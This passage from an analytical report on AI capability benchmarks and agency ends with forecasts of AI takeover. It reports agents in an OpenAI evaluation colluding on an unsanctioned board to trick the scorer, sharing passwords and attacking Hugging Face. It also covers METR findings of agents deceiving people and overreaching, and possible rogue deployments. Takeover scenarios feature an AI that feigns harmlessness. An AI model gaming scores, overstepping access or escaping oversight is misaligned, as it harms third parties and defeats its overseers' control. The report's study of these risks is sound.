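ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games test only a small part of that. Their rules are fixed, nothing in them happens by chance and each has a definite goal, unlike most of what people do. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, says that the model had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark", a claim limited to these games. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise the standard after the result. In its account of Astra, it does not discuss whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games. The foundation's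 own paper would count such training as overfitting.

### Pronouns and common sense

The ARC games leave out most of what people call common sense. A player needs a basic grasp of objects, gravity and things that pursue goals, but doesn't need to know about umbrellas, insults or rent. In 2015, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus described this everyday knowledge as a major unsolved problem for AI.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a review by Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2022), uses containers to illustrate the problem. If an object does not fit into a container, it will not fit into a smaller one. People use this fact to pack a suitcase, to follow a film in which someone else packs one, to program a robot that loads boxes and, by analogy, to cut an article to a word limit. A machine that could use this fact only to answer one type of question would not have common sense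 about containers.

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that seemed to require such knowledge. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers must be relying on what they know about sizes and containers. A pair like this is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972.

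The paired design stops some shortcuts from working. Testers pick one sentence from each pair at random. A crude rule, such as choosing the noun nearest to the pronoun, is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so on average it does no better than chance. People answer about 95 per cent correctly.

Scores rose quickly once researchers used large language models. In a 2016 contest with similar pronoun questions, the best of six programs scored 58 per cent. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his colleagues reached 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 Winograd sentences, and by November another group had reached 90.1 per cent.

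The test's designers were not satisfied, partly because the questions were easier than they had thought. In 37 of the 273 sentences, ordinary word associations give the answer away. In one example, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs much more often than trees. When another group corrected for such flaws, for lenient scoring and for leaks from the training data, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. Models that chose the right noun often failed to choose the right explanation.

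The designers had also assumed that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine would have to as well. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues concede that he was right, and judge that the test was easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately measure common sense. The test contained only one schema about what people think other people believe, and hardly anything about crafts or farming.

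Their examples of machines without common sense are from 2022 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about current systems. Their criticism of how common sense is tested holds up better. They doubt that any large set of short questions of one type can test it, because developers can always train on similar questions. They suggest longer tasks instead, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new job from verbal instructions.

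### An expense claim

A recent test of computer use comes close to that last suggestion. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives AI agents 108 tasks in ordinary programs and copies of websites, such as those of a bank and an email service. The tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

One job requires much that an office worker would call common sense. The agent has to submit an expense claim through an old-fashioned company website. It has to follow a tutorial, find the correct amount among untidy receipts and trace the order through emails and bank records. The instructions omit an employee's details, but the agent can find them in an earlier report. An email that arrives halfway through changes the task, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

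The jobs have about 27 checkpoints on average. The strict score, which Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* calls binary accuracy, counts a job only if the agent passes every checkpoint. In June 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, had a strict score of 20.6 per cent. With credit for partly finished jobs, it scored 54.8 per cent, so it earned on average about 43 per cent of the available credit on the jobs it failed. The same model had scored 83.5 per cent on an updated version of the original OSWorld, in which a typical job takes a person two minutes.

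If an agent had a 95 per cent chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints, it would pass all of them only a quarter of the time. Strict scoring is very demanding, but it suits a job like an expense claim, which is of little use if the amount is wrong. The agents lost track of stated conditions, missed messages that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked, and failed to check their work, but they rarely had trouble with clicking or coding. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Two annotators worked through every job to make sure it was possible, but that doesn't establish how often an ordinary employee would pass every checkpoint.

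Newer models do better, but it is hard to say by how much. Snorkel AI, which helped to develop the test, lists Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting twice on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, with strict scores of 31.43 and 44.33 per cent, and doesn't explain the difference. Steel.dev, which collects such results, warns that the June and August versions of the test have different tasks and grading. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted on 3 September that the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between Anthropic's own partial-credit figures, which are 55.7 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 70.6 for Opus 5. If the lower strict score for Opus 5 is roughly comparable with the June result, agents went from finishing a fifth of the jobs to nearly a third, a big improvement that still leaves them far from reliable.

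All this evidence concerns common sense in tasks done at a desk. Neither the office jobs nor the ARC games involve a robot in a real kitchen, and the games deliberately exclude social knowledge. High scores on both would not show how well a machine could cope with a crying child or a leaking pipe.

### What a fallen test shows

Machines have now passed the Winograd schemas, ARC-AGI-2 and, with the right memory features, ARC-AGI-3. Optimists conclude that AI is becoming more general, while sceptics conclude that none of these tests required general intelligence.

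Optimists can point out that a single system can now handle several kinds of test. The winner of the 2020 ARC competition was built to solve ARC puzzles, just as Deep Blue was built to play chess. Claude Opus 5 solves ARC puzzles, plays the ARC games tolerably well and completes some of the expense claims, and Anthropic did not have to build a separate program for each. That range is breadth in the ordinary sense of the word, even if no single test proves it.

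Sceptics can point to the lower scores when the format changes. In July 2026 Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but only 30.2 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, though untrained people can do both. One would expect a smaller gap if the puzzles had measured a general ability to deal with novelty. Scoring explains some of the gap, since the games penalise extra moves, and the harness may explain more. But the near-zero scores on the games in March are hard to reconcile with the idea that progress on the puzzles was progress on unfamiliar problems in general.

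The evidence supports a limited version of the optimists' view. Current systems are much broader than those of 2019, but their scores on familiar kinds of test overstate how well they will do on an unfamiliar kind. Two reasons for this are contamination and developers' choice of what to train on.

The sceptics' view also has a weakness, because anyone can call a test too narrow once a machine has passed it. To be informative, the view has to predict that the best models will do badly on the next test that people find easy. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4. If a general-purpose model did as well on that test as untrained people on the day of release, at a similar cost and with only the memory features available to customers, the result would count heavily against the sceptics, especially if secret tests from unrelated designers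 gave the same result. If the best models started near zero again, or if changing the surface details of familiar problems lowered their scores far more than people's, the optimists would have to explain why the broad abilities that models had gained over years did not carry over.

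## Long tasks and sustained independent action

Suppose an office worker has to organise a conference. She books a bigger room before anyone points out that the old one is too small, and three weeks later she is still working towards the same event. She remembers that last year's caterer came late and picks another, corrects a wrong date on the invitations, and stays within her budget. Her behaviour shows five parts of agency that an observer can check: starting tasks unasked, keeping a goal over time, remembering and learning, repairing errors, and staying within a mandate. A person or a machine can be good at some of these and bad at others. Whether intelligence requires agency depends on the definition, but power requires agency in practice, because even a brilliant system needs supervision if it loses track of its task after an hour.

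### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measurements of AI performance on long tasks come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

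The calculation starts with people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check every result. The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

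$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the agent's 50 per cent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 80 per cent when $(t/h)^{\beta}$ is a quarter, so if $\beta$ is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of four hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short.

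A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run on its own. Agents typically complete these tasks several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

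A 50 per cent horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its success on individual tasks can vary widely. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a machine.

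### From one hour to at least sixteen

| Model | Added to METR's list | 50% horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | above the range METR trusts |

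The first three horizons in the table were measured on the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. METR had first published a shorter horizon for GPT-5, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. But such revisions are too small to explain a sixteenfold rise in about thirteen months.

Forecasters who knew the data well did not expect such rapid progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best AI time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By February, Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, called the forecast much too conservative but did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

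METR's longest measurements are unreliable because finding a model's limit requires tasks that the model fails, and METR has few that are hard enough. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR has timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, too few remain to show the task length at which it would succeed half the time. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Some readers still took the result as a sign of take-off, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

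The measured speed of the trend also depends on the tasks. METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the old set of tasks and 89 days on the new one, a difference due mainly to the changed mix of tasks.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether every doubling of the time horizon is equally impressive. He reanalysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, allowing a nonlinear relation between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and the best model at the end of 2024 had one of about 40. Much of that tenfold gain may have required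 little improvement in ability. The gains since Claude 3.7 Sonnet are above the range where difficulty hardly rose, so this objection does not apply to them.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in ways that METR itself has listed. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a program scores every task, no other agents cooperate or compete, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have lasting consequences. His conclusion that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers goes too far, since software work is itself a large occupation and a system that could do none of these tasks could hardly do the messier ones. But the differences probably all make AI look more capable than it would be in most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged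 the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

In November 2026, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving on work that can be checked, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

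Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that Google and OpenAI have published on their employees' use of AI. It finds that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own allowance for impossible requests and broken tools. METR's chart implies horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

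Part of that gap comes from how METR times people. Its contractors see each problem for the first time, as a new employee would, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for this would leave a gap of three or four times. The rest could come from the messiness of real requests, or from the difference between a program that checks an answer and a colleague who judges whether it is useful.

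Results from studies of whole jobs also vary widely with how much of the job they include. Each task in OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, requires a single product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from one of 44 occupations. Professionals wrote the tasks, and other professionals compared the model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. These graders rated Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the human in 47.6 per cent of cases on the public part of the test. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for its own GPT-5.2 that December.

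The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including building designs, animations and small games. Half had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each result, and the best agent of the time passed on six projects, or 2.5 per cent. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the percentages from this study and GDPval are out of date, but the two can still be compared because they appeared within weeks of each other. GDPval tasks come with all the background and require one document, while a freelance project may require many files in unusual formats that have to fit together, so one bad drawing can spoil it.

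Running a business also involves dealing with customers over time. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers for odd requests, but it sold goods below cost and lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, although nearly all of them were Anthropic employees who already had one. When someone explained the problem, it announced that the discounts would end, but it was offering them again within days. This was the model with the one-hour horizon, but its problems had little to do with the difficulty of any single task. Newer models did better in a later phase of the trial.

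### Keeping a goal for six days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could take a research project from a question to a finished paper. They took the central question from each of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the old. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computers for experiments and open access to the web to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS. The researchers who wrote the original paper graded the agent's version.

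The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and laid out the papers. The researchers had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered thought the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They found the experiments badly motivated, the writing nearly impenetrable and the conclusions unsupported.

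Both agents were still working on a paper on the sixth day, so they kept the goal in a minimal sense. But they settled on an approach far too early. One had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas and stopped after five. The other tried six approaches in the first fourteen hours, gave up on all of them, and still had about 110 hours left when it committed to arguing that no method of this kind could work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

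Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left and very little money for writing the paper. In every run the agent managed its time and money badly, although the errors look opposite. Kirgis and colleagues think one cause may be that models learn how long work takes from human writing, even though an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

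Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The task gave the agents no way to decline to submit, which may have pushed them towards papers about negative results. A NeurIPS paper is also a high standard, which most educated adults could not meet in six days, or even in six years. These points limit what we can infer about general intelligence, but they do not explain why an agent would stop looking for a better idea when it still had money and days left.

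### Noticing and repairing errors

On a small scale, the same agents were good at catching mistakes. Five times a helper agent made up or misrepresented a result, and each time the main agent caught it, as instructed. A late experiment seemed to overturn one paper's conclusion until the agent checked the statistics and found a fault.

The agents were poor at repairing a bad plan, even when they had evidence of its flaws. Each agent could send its draft to a reviewer, a separate run of a model that was given only the draft. In about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human graders later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that they gave fatal objections about the same weight as trivial ones. The agents could have passed the question to a new helper that had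 no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

This reviewer's verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. If such reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts in training and perhaps improve the agents quickly.

People who do open-ended work expect most of their ideas to fail. METR interviewed two leading contributors to a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and both had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast record. METR estimated the budget above which human labour would be better value. This was at most $3,300 for the best models and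 zero for the worst. The result fits other METR tests, in which agents beat people at cheap, simple tasks and fall behind as budgets and difficulty grow.

### Remembering and learning after training

A language model's internal numbers normally stay fixed after release, so an agent can use what it found out the day before only if the harness supplies it again. The developer can train the model further on new material, but this is slow and can damage skills the model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have long sought continual learning, in which a system keeps improving from its own experience without such damage.

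An AI agent can get far on a long project by keeping notes. Memory features outside the model were enough to raise GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC games to near-perfect. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, a software fault wiped one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times. Each time, the agent resumed from its project files and a short description of the fault. The agent with 14 wipes did not fail in noticeably different ways from the other.

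The lost information was often an instruction. The researchers had limited the length of the papers, set a minimum time for exploration and paid for one review by an outside service. The agents acknowledged the time rules at first but later ignored them. Both papers were too long to qualify for the conference, and one agent never used its review. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this drift partly to the condensing of the record, which can remove a rule that matters later.

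An agent can also write down lessons without getting better at a task. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by researchers at Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game and could record what they had learned after each attempt. They had not improved after thirty attempts, whereas a person who has played a new game thirty times usually plays it better, even without notes. One game is weak evidence, and newer models may do better, but the result is consistent with GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. An agent that doesn't learn on the job has to do months of work with only the skills it started with.

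### Starting tasks unasked

Early in 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that language models lack persistent goals and depend on people to formulate their tasks, evaluate the results and correct them. Much ordinary use of agents fits this description, since a user supplies the goal and many agents stop too soon. On one AI research benchmark, the organisers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before the time limit.

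An incident in July 2026 is hard to describe in the same way. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company that runs the public repository of models. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated and published a report in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

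Nobody had asked the agents to communicate, divide up the work or attack anyone. One agent opened the board after concluding that it could not solve its task honestly, and within a few hours more than fifty had posted there. Their joint projects lasted days. One agent passed its work to another that had a larger budget, and some ended their own runs early to get information for the rest. The agents set themselves new tasks and checked whether their methods worked, without human help.

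The incident is weaker evidence that the agents had goals of their own. According to Greenblatt, the reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted the answers to particular tasks, or shared equipment and passwords. All of this was meant to raise a score that people had told them to pursue. A salesman who forges his figures shows initiative, but he may want only the bonus his employer offered. The claim about persistent goals could therefore still hold if limited to ultimate aims, though this would not make the incident less harmful to Hugging Face.

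We also don't know how often an agent would take such a step alone. With 1,200 agents running, only one had to open the board for the rest to join in. Most of the activity also came from an internal OpenAI model that the investigators call "highly persistent", while the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent. Persistence may vary a lot between models. It may also depend on the task, since a test with a definite answer gives an agent a clear target, whereas an agent pursuing a research idea gets no signal that it is getting closer.

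The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the report's opening, reprinted by beSpacific (2026). They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has described agents using such boards in training since May and a break-in to its own systems that continued after 13 July, but both were outside the agreed scope. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning but did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

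### Staying within a mandate

An agent can overstep its limits because it has lost track of them, as when the research agents wrote papers that were too long. It can also overstep them knowingly, which METR calls overreach. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, these agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or to appear to have completed it.

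METR also concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent than at engineering. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

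That was before the July incident. The reasons Greenblatt reports from July do not clearly contradict it, because they are about passing a test. But an agent that seeks passwords to pass a test still gains a kind of power, and its purpose may not matter to the owner of the passwords.

More capable models have not reliably been better at judging what the user wants. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but often misreads the request and goes beyond the task. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an automatic grader will reward. This is one commentator's impression, though he reports that most other users' reactions were also negative.

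Overreach and persistence may be hard to separate. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing difficult tasks also rewards it for not giving up at obstacles, and a security rule is one kind of obstacle. It is still unknown whether that is what happened in July. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers examine the worst of them, including the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training produced them.

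## What forecasters have claimed about the power of future AI

METR doubted that the agents of early 2026 could keep a large rogue deployment running against determined opposition, but according to several well-known forecasts, later systems could hold out against everyone on Earth. Such forecasts can include any of three claims: that AI will be more capable than any person, that it will be able to prevail over humanity, or that it will be able to do anything. The first is true of a superintelligence by definition, so the forecasts differ mainly in their reasoning from the first claim to the second and in whether they include the third.

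### Bostrom's superpowers

Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014), mostly in the sixth chapter, that a superintelligence could prevail over humanity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, he lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. The AI wouldn't need to start with all six, because one that was good enough at AI research could give itself the others.

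In his takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that helps improve itself. It comes to do most of this work and soon acquires any superpowers it lacks. It then makes a long-term plan while pretending to be harmless. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people first so that they can't resist.

Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the hacking superpower would be better at hacking than all the world's hackers, security firms and intelligence agencies together. An AI with several of these superpowers could obviously prevail over humanity. The hard step is the earlier one, from an AI that is about as good at research as its makers to one that outclasses everybody combined. Bostrom relies on rapid self-improvement for that step. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's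 argument, turns the result into the premise that the first superintelligence could bring "any resources on earth, including humans, under its control".

Bostrom's main reason for linking intelligence to power is the history of our own species. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) writes that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth, and that brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. The publisher's description of his paperback of the same title (Bostrom, 2016) compares us with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on us than on themselves, and concludes that a superintelligence "could become very powerful". The book also lists advantages machines could have over brains, such as faster parts, more memory and software that is easy to copy.

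In some passages an AI spreads through much of the reachable universe. Bostrom attributes this to a "wise singleton", a patient and united agent with no opponents. He thinks human intelligence would be enough for such an agent to do this, so most of the power in these passages comes from having plenty of time and no rivals.

Bostrom had come closer to the third claim about a decade earlier, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be unrivalled, "able to bring about almost any possible outcome" and to thwart any attempt to stop it. Because of the words "almost" and "possible", this is still not a claim of omnipotence. He bases it on the superintelligence's superior planning and the technologies it could develop, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. He says that a superintelligence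 would quickly develop any technology we can now foresee, but he hardly discusses the laboratories, materials and trials this would take.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that has warned about superintelligence for many years. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the second claim, and its sixth chapter is called "We'd Lose".

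*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the book's website, treats the laws of physics as the limit and argues that human brains are nowhere near it. It says that physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours, or more, and that never sleep and can copy themselves. Even strong superiority on one or two dimensions, it adds, "may suffice for a decisive advantage". *Resources for Chapter 6* lists objections that the chapter answers, including that a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics and that developing decisive technology would take a long time.

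*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* answers "No" and accepts that greater intelligence "may not always translate directly into greater power". But it argues that bottlenecks give us no reason to expect AI to stall close to human ability. Human intelligence has many limits too, yet it got people to the Moon and put them far ahead of chimpanzees.

The website argues that a decisive gap between AI and people *could* open. This is more careful than the book's title, which is true only if the gap opens every time and is wide enough that nobody recovers. It is also more careful than the way some admirers put it. A favourable review, *Book Review*, sums up the start of the book's explanation as "Intelligence Lets You Do All The Things". To describe how a takeover could happen, the book tells a long story about a fictional AI that escapes and wins. Such a story can show that a takeover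 isn't absurd without showing how likely one is.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates its AI research during 2027 and has superintelligent AI around the end of that year. In one ending, the company and the government keep racing against China and trust an AI that only pretends to share their aims. They give it factories, robots and military work, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and makes its AI safer, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

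So the scenario makes the second claim about one possible future. Its AI wins partly because people who are afraid of losing to China give it much of what it needs. This route to power is more realistic than one in which intelligence alone is enough, but it requires people to make a long series of bad decisions.

The companion papers cover computing power, timelines, the speed of AI research, the goals of AI systems and security. The scenario supports its account of the build-up of robot factories by citing how quickly car makers switched to military production in the Second World War. The scenario and its companion papers offer little evidence beyond the story itself for the rest of the takeover, including how the AI fools everyone who is watching it.

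### Davis's charges against Bostrom

Ernest Davis, the New York University computer scientist who worked on the Winograd schemas, reviewed Bostrom's book soon after it came out. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) calls the opening chapters the best survey of the subject he has seen, but criticizes the rest for relying on unsupported assumptions, three of which concern intelligence and power.

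The first claim is that intelligence is a single quantity that could grow almost without limit. Davis agrees that processing speed and memory are like this, but says that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence and that they don't seem to explain why some people are cleverer than others. He expected Bostrom to call the single quantity a simplification, but he objects that important conclusions depend on it, especially that AI will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Bostrom also borrows Yudkowsky's point that Einstein and a village idiot are very close in intelligence compared with a man and a mouse. Davis accepts this but denies that AI must therefore go quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's, since we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about what all people have in common.

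He also doesn't think that a human-level machine becomes superintelligent just by running faster, since "all that running faster does is to save you time". If one machine is ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one can, but it takes ten times as long.

The second assumption is that a large gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans spectacular power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to a mouse. Davis asks, "but what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have much larger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

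The third is "virtual omnipotence". Davis writes that in Bostrom's scenarios a superintelligence can easily outwit the united efforts of eight billion people. Davis finds this belief clearest in the benefits Bostrom promises from a friendly superintelligence, which would virtually eliminate the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics and, once in sole charge, would end wars.

### What MIRI's reply answers

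In its 2015 reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI says that all three charges overstate what Bostrom claimed. It answers some of them better than others.

On treating intelligence as a single quantity, MIRI quotes Bostrom as saying that his growth equations are "intended for illustration only" and that one could represent intelligence as a profile of many abilities. Bostrom had mentioned an AI with an IQ of 6,455 to make the point that we could infer nothing from such a number about what the AI could do. He also expected growth to slow near the physical limits of information processing. Davis had allowed for most of this. He concedes in a footnote to his review that the size of the universe would set a limit, and he objected mainly to the claims that depend on the simplification.

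MIRI has a better answer to that complaint, taken from the philosopher David Chalmers. If people can build systems that program better than they do, and those systems can build even better ones, programming ability should rise. Chalmers assumes that other reasoning abilities would rise with it, so the argument doesn't require anyone to measure "intelligence". But it does depend on that assumption, and MIRI lists as an open question whether the other abilities might lag far behind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives a reason to take that possibility seriously, since it predicts that AI will combine superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman ability in others. Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, which is evidence for Chalmers's assumption, though not for abilities such as political strategy that hardly any benchmark measures.

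The reply to "virtual omnipotence" is the strongest. People have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has many limits, so an AI could have the same advantage over people without being all-powerful. Davis's evidence is also weaker than it looks, because in the passage about asteroids and volcanoes, Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might only stop these hazards from threatening our survival, for example by settling people in space. However, the reply does not show that AI would gain a decisive advantage.

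MIRI responds to the elephant comparison by arguing that the possible gaps between machines and brains are far larger than those between mammals, and that machines would gain their advantages in ways that evolution could hardly have produced. This reasoning makes both the elephant and the chimpanzee poor guides to AI, so MIRI can't use it to dismiss the elephant comparison, which favours Davis, and still rely on the chimpanzee comparison, which favours Bostrom.

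### A century of thought in an hour

The reply covers speed in the most detail. Bostrom had written that a mind a million times faster than a human brain is physically possible. Light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. In one hour, a mind that fast would do a million hours of thinking, or about 114 years. MIRI's figures are about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 years in three months.

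Saving time can decide who wins a contest, which is a good answer to the remark that speed only saves time. A chess program with ten seconds per move will usually beat a copy of itself with one second, although the copy could find the same moves given the same time. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* imagines a company with a potion that makes its staff work ten times faster, and claims the company would take over the world unless a rival got hold of the potion. That exaggerates what one company could do with faster staff, but the condition about rivals is important, because a fast AI has much less of an advantage if others have fast AI too.

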